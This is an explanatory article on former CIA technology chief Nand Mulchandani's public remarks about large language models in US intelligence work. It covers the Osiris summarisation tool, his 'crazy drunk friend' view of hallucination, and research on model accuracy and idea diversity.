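# Nand Mulchandani on generative AI and large language models in US intelligence

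## Who Mulchandani is and what he was speaking about

Nand Mulchandani is an American software entrepreneur who served as the first chief technology officer (CTO) of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 2022 to 2025. In 2023 and 2024 he spoke publicly about generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video on request. His main subject was large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He wanted the CIA to use them widely, but compared them to a "crazy, drunk friend". He favoured what he called the co-pilot model, in which the software helps with a task and a human analyst makes the judgement.

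### From start-ups to the Pentagon

Mulchandani grew up in Mountain View, California, where his father was an engineer at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He studied computer science and mathematics at Cornell and joined Sun Microsystems in 1991. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, he designed compilers at Sun (programs that turn the code people write into instructions a machine can run) and earned a patent. From 1996 he worked at four start-ups in succession, and larger companies bought all four: Oracle bought Oblix, VMware bought Determina, Cisco bought OpenDNS and Citrix bought ScaleXtreme. When it announced his appointment, the CIA (2022) listed him as co-founder and chief executive of all four, though by his own account he joined OpenDNS as its chief executive.

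He describes his move into government as an accident. After the last sale he spent a year at Stanford and another at Harvard's Kennedy School, preparing to run for office, but never ran. "And so, I have this degree, and I'm unemployed", he told the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*. Someone introduced him to Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general who was setting up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's hub for bringing AI into the armed forces. Shanahan needed a CTO, and Mulchandani, who had never set foot in the Pentagon, took the job. He stayed at the centre from 2019 to 2022 and was acting director for part of that time.

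Mulchandani came to the CIA after about three years of getting a large bureaucracy to adopt AI and more than two decades in business software and security. He spoke about LLMs as someone who buys technology and builds products with it, not as an AI researcher. In 2024 he said the CIA approached the companies that make the models as "a smart customer".

### The job, and what lay outside it

William Burns took over as CIA director in 2021 and added China and technology to the agency's main priorities. He set up a mission centre for technology and other transnational issues and created the post of CTO. The CIA announced Mulchandani's appointment on 29 April 2022, and he started in June, according to the Potomac Officers Club's profile *Nand Mulchandani*. He spent most of his first year on a technology strategy for the whole agency.

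Fast Company's *The CIA’s CTO and deputy director explain the future of spying*, an interview from the South by Southwest festival in Austin, gives the best account of what that involved. Burns and his deputy, David Cohen, had asked Mulchandani for two changes. The first was a "one CIA" approach to technology, which was scattered across the agency's work in analysis, covert action and counterintelligence. Mulchandani argued that AI needs many small projects to add up to a common platform, because the gains come from scale. He knew this went against the agency's habits, since spying is traditionally small and secret. The second change was to forecast what biotechnology, computing or space technology would be like in two years and in five. The CIA had long made such forecasts about global security, but he called it "a brand-new thing" for technology.

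Metis Strategy's *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024) describes Mulchandani as Burns's principal technology adviser. In it he concedes that the CIA had not engaged with technology companies as deeply as it needed to, and says one of his big changes is "how we lean into, integrate, and talk to the tech industry".

Other people held more direct responsibility for AI. Lakshmi Raman was the agency's chief AI officer when she appeared in the CIA's *Spies Supercharged* (2024), another episode of the podcast, and she still held that title in September 2025, when she spoke on a panel covered in DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025). The announcement of Mulchandani's job mentions "artificial intelligence" only in the name of his previous employer. It is hard to tell from outside where Raman's authority over AI ended and his over technology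 began.

Mulchandani's office did not build Osiris, the CIA's LLM tool that he discussed most. A unit called the Open Source Enterprise developed the agency's chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *The CIA says it’s building a ChatGPT-style generative AI chatbot* (2023). That report predates the public use of the name Osiris, but the description matches. The unit's director, Randy Nixon, explained the project to the press. The subtitle of Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT* credits the CTO with confirming the project, but the article itself attributes the confirmation to Nixon.

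Two copies of the interview that Mulchandani gave the Associated Press (AP) in May 2024 also describe Osiris differently. *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), on *Fortune*'s website, lists the tool "among projects he oversees", while the other copy has "among agency projects". The safer reading is that he was a senior official with a stake in Osiris who had not built it himself.

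Mulchandani stepped down in June 2025 and, by Hoover's account, continued to advise the CIA. The Hoover Institution's *Former CIA Chief Technology Officer Joins Hoover* (2025) announced on 15 October that he was joining as a visiting fellow for 2025–26, to work on defence technology and on how governments can avoid technical surprise. He still used the title of visiting fellow in April 2026, in HumanX's *Nand Mulchandani*, a speaker's page for a conference in San Francisco. The undated staff page of the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator*, the programme he joined, does not list him among its visiting fellows, so it is unclear whether he still holds the fellowship.

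### How a language model writes

An LLM is a program that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness that favours the likelier candidates, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the slightly longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. In symbols, the probability that the model assigns to a whole text of *n* tokens is a product of these single steps:

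P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the token that really follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers a little so that the right token becomes more probable. After enough repetitions the model can continue almost any passage in a plausible way.

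The basic procedure produces plausible sentences but never checks them against the world. For many questions this does little harm. The statement that Paris is the capital of France appears so often in internet text that the most likely continuation is also the true one. But suppose someone asks where a minor provincial official was born, and the training text doesn't contain the answer. The calculation still produces probabilities, and they favour whatever usually fills such a gap. To use invented figures for a typical pattern, it might give 30% to the provincial capital, 20% to the next largest city, and small shares to other places. The program then picks a city, and the sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Paris. A false or invented statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucination. Readers can't spot one by its style, because the same calculation produces good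 grammar and a confident tone whether the content is right or wrong.

Breaking Defense's *Treat AI as your 'crazy drunk friend,' not like 'peanut butter'* (2023), a report on one of Mulchandani's speeches, says more bluntly that such a model does not actually "know" any facts. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it is too strong if it suggests that the answers are usually wrong, since models reproduce well-documented facts quite reliably. The reporter contrasts LLMs with earlier AI expert systems, which reasoned from axioms that their programmers had entered as certainly true. He adds that a system working with probabilities may answer the same question differently at different times, which makes its errors harder to anticipate. Gleeson's *Intelligence and Technology* (2023), published in the CIA's journal, similarly says that chatbots mimic human intelligence but do not understand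 the information they handle in the way that people do.

Many products now search for documents before they answer, and many models write out lengthy intermediate steps first. The models still produce their text token by token.

### Open sources and the people who read them

Open-source intelligence is drawn from public or commercially available material. Cohen's examples in Austin were scientific papers, conference talks and journalism. The CIA is one of the 18 government agencies and offices in the US intelligence community, and it is responsible for guiding how the others handle such material.

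The term is unrelated to open-source software, but Mulchandani used it in both senses within a few minutes, which can confuse readers of his interviews. He told the AP about an "open-source analyst", meaning someone who reads public material. He also said that the CIA was evaluating LLMs "both commercial-grade and open source", where "open source" meant models that their developers release for others to run and modify.

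Intelligence analysts, unlike the officers who recruit spies, read what spies, sensors and public sources bring in, work out what it means, and tell policymakers what is happening, what may happen next and how sure anyone can be. Teams of analysts build profiles of foreign leaders to predict how they will behave (The New York Times, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders*, 2025). The material is poor, and some of it is deliberately false. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, likens the work to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing the pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle (quoted in Bajak, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, 2024).

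Analysts therefore work under strict rules about evidence. These rules, and the habits by which analysts source, weigh and explain their judgements, make up their tradecraft. Mulchandani described its core requirement in the AP interview when he said that analysts must be able, "with full certainty", to annotate and explain the data they cite and how they reach their conclusions. (On the CIA podcast a year earlier, he had used the word more loosely, for the know-how the agency has built up over 75 years.) An analyst who copies an invented sentence from a chatbot has broken that requirement, however good the rest of the summary is. Much of what Mulchandani said about LLMs concerns this problem.

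### The public record

Mulchandani's known public statements as CTO in 2023 and 2024 are few enough to list.

- **March 2023:** *The Langley Files*, which the CIA (2023) posted on 9 March as his first interview about the job.
- **March 2023:** the joint interview with Cohen at South by Southwest, for Fast Company.
- **September 2023:** the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, where Breaking Defense reported his "crazy drunk friend" comparison.
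- **January 2024:** a podcast recording in Washington for the venture capital firm a16z, in which Mulchandani, Casado and Harris (2024), in *Intelligence in the Age of AI with new CTO of the CIA*, discussed analysts and AI; the firm posted it on 11 March.
- **May 2024:** the AP interview, which *Fortune* carried on 20 May, and further remarks in the AP report on intelligence agencies that followed on 23 May.
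- **September 2024:** *Technovation*, the podcast of the consultancy Metis Strategy, on 5 September.

He gave at least one more podcast interview as CTO, which appears undated in Chartable's *Tech at the CIA*. In the January 2025 New York Times story, he also praised a CIA chatbot that plays foreign leaders.

Mulchandani's published views on LLMs come mostly from the Billington summit and the two AP pieces. Frank Bajak wrote both pieces, and they overlap enough that they may draw on the same conversation. On *The Langley Files*, Mulchandani mentioned AI only in passing, partly to joke that a robot might one day have his job, and did not bring up language models. The Fast Company interview includes a line about using AI to "supercharge" the CIA's open-source centre, but Cohen said it, not Mulchandani.

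The quotations also need to be read with some care, because the AP and Fast Company edited their interviews for length and clarity, and Breaking Defense joined fragments of his speech with ellipses and bracketed words. His general meaning is still clear enough, but it would be unwise to base an argument on a single adjective.

Mulchandani told the AP that Osiris was the only LLM tool the CIA had disclosed. He declined to name the companies whose models it used, and Bajak reported that he would not say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. His general statements about what LLMs can and cannot do may therefore be based on experience with tools that people outside the agency cannot examine.

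He was also speaking for his employer. *The Langley Files* is a CIA production, and his trip to Austin was also a recruiting pitch. When he called Osiris "an absolute home run" in the interview with Bajak, he gave no error rates and no comparison with analysts working without it, so the phrase is evidence of little more than official enthusiasm. His warnings deserve somewhat more weight, since an official promoting a technology has less to gain from discussing its faults. They still warrant some skepticism, because caution about AI also makes an intelligence agency look responsible.

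## What he said the CIA used language models for

### More material than anyone can read

In 1941 the forerunner of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise was reading foreign newspapers and collecting foreign radio broadcasts. Television, the internet, social media and commercial datasets have since added more material. Martin and Manson (2023), in *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China*, quote the unit's director, Randy Nixon, as saying that the amount could now be "daunting and at times unusable". On a podcast by the defence publisher Janes, Nixon called this scale "our greatest weakness today" and hoped that language models would summarise the material and pick out what mattered.

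When Bajak asked Mulchandani in May 2024 for the CIA's most important uses of LLMs, he replied "Primary is summarization", again giving the reason that no open-source analyst could digest everything that came in each day. He called it a "game-changer" for insights into sentiment and global trends. Later in the interview he said AI could also have a "huge impact" on brainstorming and productivity, but summarisation was the only use he described as established.

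He also told Bajak that generative AI was mostly good as a virtual assistant looking for "the needle in the needle stack". That is a different task from summarizing. A summary of a thousand news items about a country's mood keeps what most of them have in common, so it could leave out the one item that contains an early sign of a coup. Mulchandani said that analysts "dig into specifics" after reading the summaries, which helps if the summaries have led them to the right items.

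Mulchandani wanted to "broaden the discussion beyond just LLMs", and said the CIA used other AI tools to process its huge intake of foreign-language material, including video. Nixon told Janes that machine translation worked very well for some languages and only passably for others, so his linguists checked the drafts. One wrong word can change the meaning of a whole text. Linda Weissgold, who retired as the CIA's deputy director for analysis in 2023, described another of these older tools to Bajak. It alerted analysts at home to important developments, but because the details were classified, analysts learned only that they should come in and look.

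### How Osiris works

Osiris starts from the unclassified material that the Open Source Enterprise collects around the world. Other AI tools sort, transcribe and translate the material before the language model summarises it, so a mistranslated phrase can reach a summary even if the language model summarises the text correctly.

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, describes the next stage. The model condenses the material into summaries, and analysts can then question a chatbot about it. The summaries are annotated, and Nixon promised that users would be able to see the original source of whatever they were reading. The chatbot's answers would be "also sourced". Ewbank adds that analysts can use the chatbot to question their assumptions or explore alternative scenarios.

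The CIA has not explained how Osiris connects a statement to its source. The common method is retrieval-augmented generation. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and marks which one supports each statement. According to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*, the CIA is building this technique into analysts' daily work, so Osiris may well use it. The citations make answers quicker to check, but someone still has to check them, because a model can misreport a passage it cites correctly.

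Nixon announced on 26 September 2023 that the tool would arrive soon and would be open to the whole intelligence community, but not to policymakers or the public. It probably arrived within days. *Open Source at a Critical Point in History* (2024), by Daniel Richard, another senior CIA official, dates the launch of a platform with AI-written summaries of world events to the end of the 2023 fiscal year, which closed on 30 September. Richard doesn't name the platform, but his description fits Osiris. By May 2024 thousands of analysts were using Osiris, and Nixon's unit had begun to teach its staff how to question language models, since a useful answer may take several questions.

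Ewbank insists that Osiris "does not produce analytic products", meaning the finished assessments in which an agency gives its judgement. She says it only helps specialists make sense of a large volume of material. The distinction is real but limited, because the software still influences which events an analyst reads about first. Analysts can check a claim in a summary by following its citation, but the citations won't lead them to reports that the summary left out.

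### A home run without a score

Mulchandani gave no figures to support his "home run" claim, and there appears to be no published measurement of the tool's accuracy or benefit. Richard calls the platform "transformational" and reports that unnamed leaders in commercial AI had praised it as one of the best uses of language models, but he gives no figures either. The number of users is some evidence that analysts find Osiris convenient, but not that its summaries are right or that assessments have improved.

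The CIA could test this by taking a random sample of summaries, having linguists compare every sentence with its source, and counting the unsupported statements and important omissions. It could also give the same question to two groups of analysts, one with Osiris and one without, and compare their speed and mistakes. The agency may have done all this privately.

Intelligence officials have published figures for at least one other AI project. Bajak reports that in Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking, a contractor's AI found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. The public has less information than this about Osiris, although the Sable Spear figures count suspects rather than proven cases and cover the whole system, not just the generative part, which wrote summaries of the evidence.

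There is some reason to keep such a tool secret, even though its sources are public. In November 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported a breach of an open-source analysis system that affected the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and involved no classified information. Starks does not name the system, so it may not have been Osiris. He quotes Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress as saying that an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns about American priorities and blind spots. A chatbot's log of questions would be valuable to an adversary for the same reason.

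### Many models, no single vendor

Osiris runs on several commercial models, and Mulchandani did not want the CIA to depend on any one of them. He told Bajak that the agency was "evaluating and using practically all the high-runner LLMs". His reason was that models kept "leapfrogging one another with each new release", so the best choice could change within months.

A drawback of this policy is that the CIA has to test again whenever it switches models, because two models may summarise the same article differently and a prompt that works well with one may work badly with another. Customising a model makes switching harder still. Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Innovation*, recommended that agencies license commercial models and train them further on their own data. An agency that does so has to repeat the training when it switches to a better model. Retrieval makes switching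 easier because the documents stay outside the model.

The CIA has kept to the policy. Israel Soong, deputy director of its Office of AI, said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that the agency works with four major cloud providers and can sometimes offer staff a new model within seven to ten days of its release.

By 2026 there was a second argument for using several vendors. Earlier that year the AI company Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions that kept its models out of domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which the company challenged in court. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that in April Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company"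 constrain its use of AI. He did not name Anthropic. Mulchandani had worried about missing better models, while Ellis wanted no supplier to be able to set terms. Having several vendors helps with both concerns, and also when the government bans one of them.

### The two-year timetable

*Intelligence Innovation* came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advisory group on technology and national security. In it, Usher and colleagues urged agencies to "incorporate and begin using enterprise-level generative AI tools" within two years, by April 2026. They called the goal ambitious but achievable, and wanted agencies to move from pilot projects to deploying the tools at scale.

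When Bajak asked whether he agreed, Mulchandani said the CIA was "all in 100%" and had beaten the timeline "by a big margin", since it already had generative AI in production. Software is in production when people use it for real work rather than testing it.

Whether he was right depends on what the target required. If agencies only had to *begin* using such tools, the CIA had met it about six months before the report came out, assuming that the platform Richard describes was Osiris. If they had to deploy them at scale, his claim is weaker. Osiris had thousands of users, but it handled only open-source material, and Mulchandani said that much of the work of building AI into the agency's other systems lay ahead, adding, "These are early days". His claim also covered only the CIA, while the timetable was for the whole intelligence community.

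The deadline has passed, and the public evidence is still mostly a count of projects. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, but did not separate language models from other kinds of AI. In MeriTalk's undated report, Soong said the agency had finished an initial phase of adoption and begun to expand. This suggests that "early days" described 2024 better than "by a big margin" did.

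### Data that has to stay apart

Mulchandani thought the main obstacle was that the CIA keeps its information in separate compartments, and that "in many cases, the separation of data is not for security but legal reasons". His plan for a common AI platform depended on connecting systems that the agency could not simply merge. He saw little cultural resistance to AI among staff.

He gave no example, but the CIA's 2017 rules on information about Americans provide one. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share such information only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The Cipher Brief's *Technology Advances Prompt Changes in CIA Collection Procedures* dates the approval of the CIA's procedures to 17 January 2017. The procedures require special handling of, among other things, private communications that the CIA obtained without any participant's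 consent and has not yet evaluated. According to a summary quoted in emptywheel's *Robert Eatinger Brags That CIA Complies with Law Passed 2 Years Ago* (2017), the agency had to store these communications separately, limit access to specially trained employees, keep auditable records of activity, and destroy the communications within five years of collecting them. The CIA's *Statement on the Release of the Central Intelligence Agency's Updated Executive Order procedures* mentions limited exceptions.

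If the CIA trained a language model on such messages and gave it to all its analysts, someone without the special training might ask an innocent question and receive an answer based on a message they were not allowed to read. The agency could delete the stored message after five years, but the model might retain what it had learned from it. John Beieler, the AI lead at ODNI, told Bajak that nobody can make a model forget one piece of information with "a robust empirical guarantee" that it is gone.

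Retrieval avoids much of this. The messages stay in their own store, the search program checks the user's permissions before it fetches anything, and the agency can delete a message in the ordinary way. But two analysts who ask the same question may get different answers, and they may not know what the search left out. The CIA would also have to control where the answers go, since a summary of a restricted message can be as sensitive as the message. Mulchandani mentioned "really interesting technologies" for combining data while preserving encryption and privacy controls, but didn't name any.

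Most of these restrictions don't apply to Osiris because it uses open sources, which may be one reason it came early. But some still do. The intelligence community counts data it buys as open-source, including location records from mobile phones, and Martin and Manson note that ODNI itself has raised concerns about such purchases. Nixon told them that the CIA closely follows US privacy law. Usher and colleagues add that commercial models were trained on internet text containing information about Americans, and they wanted ODNI to settle whether agencies may use those models.

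### The chatbot that plays foreign leaders

In January 2025 The New York Times reported on a different kind of CIA tool, which lets analysts talk with virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Mulchandani called it "a fantastic example of an app" that the CIA had been able to put into use in a "cheaper, faster fashion". The CIA had developed the tool over the previous two years, so work on it was probably under way when he told the AP that Osiris was the only LLM tool the agency had disclosed.

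This praise was for how the CIA had built the chatbot, not for how well it predicts anyone's behaviour. A large part of Mulchandani's job was to make it easier for technology companies to sell to the agency, and he showed the reporters a six-foot chart of the approvals needed for a contract. A quick, cheap project was good publicity for that effort. Nover remarks in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders* that the CIA, unusually, wanted the public to know about this project.

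The chatbot's accuracy is much harder to check than that of Osiris. An analyst can compare a summary with the article it came from, but no document records how a president would respond to a blockade that hasn't happened. If the CIA advises policymakers against the blockade, or events take another course, nobody will ever find out. The chatbot may also sound convincing because it reproduces the style of a leader's speeches, but leaders use speeches to mislead as well as to inform. And if the developers gave it the CIA's own profile of the leader, its agreement with that profile wouldn't be independent evidence that the profile is right.

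The CIA could partly test the chatbot by restricting it to material from before a certain date, asking it to put probabilities on decisions that the leader made afterwards, and comparing its record with that of analysts who had the same material. The underlying model would also have to predate those decisions, or its training data might include the outcomes. The test would need many cases. Rhombus Power, the contractor behind Sable Spear, told Bajak that its generative AI had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is impressive, but without a list of the company's other forecasts, no one can tell how often an 80% prediction comes true. The New York Times story mentions no test of the CIA's chatbot. Analysts could still use the chatbot to rehearse a conversation or come up with questions, where a wrong answer does less harm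 than in a forecast.

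## The "crazy, drunk friend": unreliable facts and useful surprises

Mulchandani made the comparison at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he wanted analysts to treat AI as "what I call the crazy drunk friend" because it can offer "something so far outside of your range" that it opens up new directions. In the same speech, he warned that "we're going to be incredibly challenged" on tasks that require precision. He advised analysts not to trust AI's facts, but to let its odd suggestions break their habits of thought.

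When Bajak asked him to elaborate in May 2024, Mulchandani described a friend at a bar whose remark "pushes you outside your normal conceptual boundary". He linked the benefit to the moments when models hallucinate, so even a false statement could be useful, which is harder to defend than the claim that an unfamiliar truth can help. He had said much the same about errors in 2023, when Breaking Defense reported him saying that a wrong answer can help if it makes analysts look at a problem differently.

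Reporters supplied some of the wording that appears alongside Mulchandani's comparison. The explanation of probability in the Breaking Defense article is the reporter's own, and "bias-prone fibbers", in the AP story that Fortune (2024) carried on 23 May, is Bajak's paraphrase.

### The argument in steps

Mulchandani never set out his reasoning formally, but his remarks on the two occasions amount to this:

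1. Generative AI is probabilistic, so its output is not precise.
2. Some tasks tolerate an answer that is "close enough", and others don't.
3. Experts suffer from conceptual blindness.
4. A remark from outside an expert's range can therefore help, even if it is wrong.

Mulchandani said that art, poetry and painting can tolerate errors, while precise mathematics and the design of aeroplanes and skyscrapers cannot. Summarisation, the CIA's main use for language models, falls somewhere in between. A wrong name or date in a summary can do harm, though a slightly loose account of a country's mood may not.

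Conceptual blindness, as he used the term, means that "domain experts" are unaware of things far outside their "purview or training". This is worse than ordinary ignorance, because an economist who knows she is ignorant of metallurgy can call a metallurgist, but she won't if it never occurs to her that metallurgy matters. The friend helps by mentioning metals, even if everything else in the remark is wrong.

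Mulchandani concluded that AI and "logic-based systems", software that follows fixed rules, "offer very different benefits for different types of problems", and that applying AI equally to everything "is just not going to work". Breaking Defense connects this with his phrase "peanut butter", something people spread evenly over everything, but reports only that he used it "elsewhere". An agency that followed this advice might use a conventional program to add up a suspect's bank transfers and a language model to propose reasons for them.

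He also told Bajak that models can be "biased and narrowly focused", which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. He gave no example, and the remark is in some tension with his view that models offer useful surprises, since a narrowly focused model should produce few of them. The two ideas can both be true if a model's narrow range of ideas is still new to a particular expert. But the surprises would soon run out, and a thousand experts who consulted the same model would get much the same ones.

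### Twenty suggestions and twenty facts

Some invented numbers show how a source that is nearly always wrong can be worth consulting, while one that is nearly always right can be unsafe to copy. Suppose an analyst asks a model for 20 explanations of a strange troop movement, and each has a 5% chance of being useful. The probability that at least one is useful is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Now suppose the model writes a briefing that contains 20 factual claims, each 98% reliable. The probability that all of them are right is

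0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The list of mostly useless suggestions contains at least one useful suggestion about 64% of the time, and about one in three of the highly reliable briefings contains at least one error.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the success or failure of one item doesn't change the odds for the others. Items in real output probably aren't independent. If the 20 explanations are really five ideas in different words, the chance of a useful one drops to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, which illustrates the rabbit hole problem. If factual errors cluster, more briefings will be error-free, but the rest will contain more errors on average.

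The example also leaves out the effort spent on bad ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an idea can never have negative value, because people can always throw it away, so anyone searching for the best idea should welcome variance. This works well for product ideas, which a customer survey can quickly rule out. But a false explanation for a troop movement can stay plausible for months and take up the time of linguists and satellites. Mulchandani's argument is strongest where bad suggestions are easy to reject.

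### Does probability rule out precision?

A system with probabilistic output can still be precise. If a model gives the right token a probability of 99.99%, random selection will hardly ever pick a wrong one. Developers can also reduce the randomness almost to zero with a setting called temperature. That makes the output more repeatable, but if the model ranks a wrong answer highest, users will get the same wrong answer every time.

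Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to two causes. One is the initial training on large amounts of text. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

This holds when the possible wrong answers far outnumber the right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they usually are after this stage. A model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones when the truth follows a pattern, as spelling does, and the errors then disappear. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. So if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least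 20% of birthdays wrong.

The other cause is the way developers grade models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, points out that a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

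*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing stops paying.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have not been trained further after their initial training. A database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, with "I don't know" as the reply to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be little use to an analyst looking for new ideas. The researchers cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or lose part of the range of valid ones. This gives Mulchandani's comparison to a drunk friend more theoretical support than he claimed, because some of the errors and some of the surprises may have the same source.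 Users can still separate the two by asking for wild ideas in one request and sourced facts in another.

How often a model gets answers wrong depends heavily on how readily it declines to answer. On one factual test in OpenAI's summary, two small models had similar shares of correct answers, 22% for the newer one and 24% for the older. The newer model declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older one declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

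Larger models have also improved. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall in law, health, business and other fields, on which a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from which the firm removed questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 68%, but scores 46, which implies about 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. An agency that worried more about false answers than missing ones would choose Gemini. Mulchandani's distrust of the friend's facts is still sound advice, although the risk now varies a great deal between models.

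His 2024 remark about mathematics, "I wouldn't yet use these systems for doing precise math", is now the most outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and has already helped to solve long-open problems. In 2026, computer programs have also checked AI-written proofs of new results step by step.

Part of the improvement comes from models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in steps, went through the letters one at a time and correctly counted one.

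Proof checkers add a stronger safeguard. A checker is a conventional program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so people no longer have to trust the model's reasoning. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. This is close to what Mulchandani recommended in his "peanut butter" remarks, which was to combine AI with a logic-based system and use each for what it does well. He seems not to have expected the combination to succeed at precise mathematics so soon.

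This success does not transfer directly to his other examples. Engineers have simulations and building codes, but no program certifies a whole skyscraper the way a checker certifies a proof. Verification is even harder for intelligence analysts, because no program can confirm that a general is bluffing.

### Do models widen anyone's thinking?

Mulchandani offered no evidence for conceptual blindness, though the idea is plausible. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brucks and Huang, who found that repeated practice at a creative task strengthens familiar lines of thought and makes people's ideas less novel. A career spent on one country's politics might narrow an analyst's thinking in a similar way.

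The best recent evidence that AI can help comes from *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 148 three-person teams a 40-minute product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams had a language model only during the search, some only during selection, and some not at all. Access during the search raised the number of distinct ideas from about 4 to about 20, and experts rated those teams' final proposals 0.83 standard deviations more creative than those of teams without AI. If each idea had the invented 5% chance of being useful from the example above, going from 4 ideas to 20 would raise the chance of getting at least one useful idea from 19% to 64%.

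Teams given AI late showed no detectable gain in creativity. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the extra ones came after the team had compared its options, and members often pasted them in almost unchanged without mentioning them in the team chat. If the result carries over to intelligence work, analysts should consult the AI before narrowing the list of explanations, while they can still weigh a bad suggestion against the others.

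A larger pool of ideas is not necessarily more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas collected from MBA students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. Potential customers preferred GPT-4's ideas, which took 35 of the top 40 places, but those ideas were much more alike. On a measure of how much ideas differ in meaning, the students scored 0.773 and GPT-4 scored 0.585 when it had no examples to follow.

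Some of the researchers' other results could illustrate the rabbit hole problem. The model o3-mini produced a disproportionate number of desk organisers and scored 0.495. Repeatedly telling another model to make its ideas bolder did not produce variety, as many of the ideas converged on adding scents.

Experiments with people who use AI show a similar split. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI suggestions improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. AI can also narrow an individual's range. In a 2024 experiment summarised in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used an AI image generator for a design task produced less varied and less original work than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and often copied elements of the AI's pictures. An experiment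 with 24 people, *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), found that groups with AI came up with fewer ideas of their own, with no significant change in quality.

These results pose a problem for an agency that wants to cure conceptual blindness. One analyst may gain a new perspective from a model, but if every analyst on the team gains the same one, the team has replaced its old blind spots with new, shared ones. Mulchandani described the first effect but didn't discuss the second, although his remark about the rabbit hole came close.

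Terwiesch and colleagues found ways to reduce the sameness. Mixing ideas from four companies' models raised diversity to 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score, which is another argument for the CIA's habit of using many vendors. Asking one model to answer as a series of randomly chosen characters, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, gave 0.757. More eccentric characters, such as Martians, produced kinds of ideas that the students had hardly explored, but those ideas were still similar to one another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared simulated participants with human ones, likewise found that ordinary characters increased variety the most.

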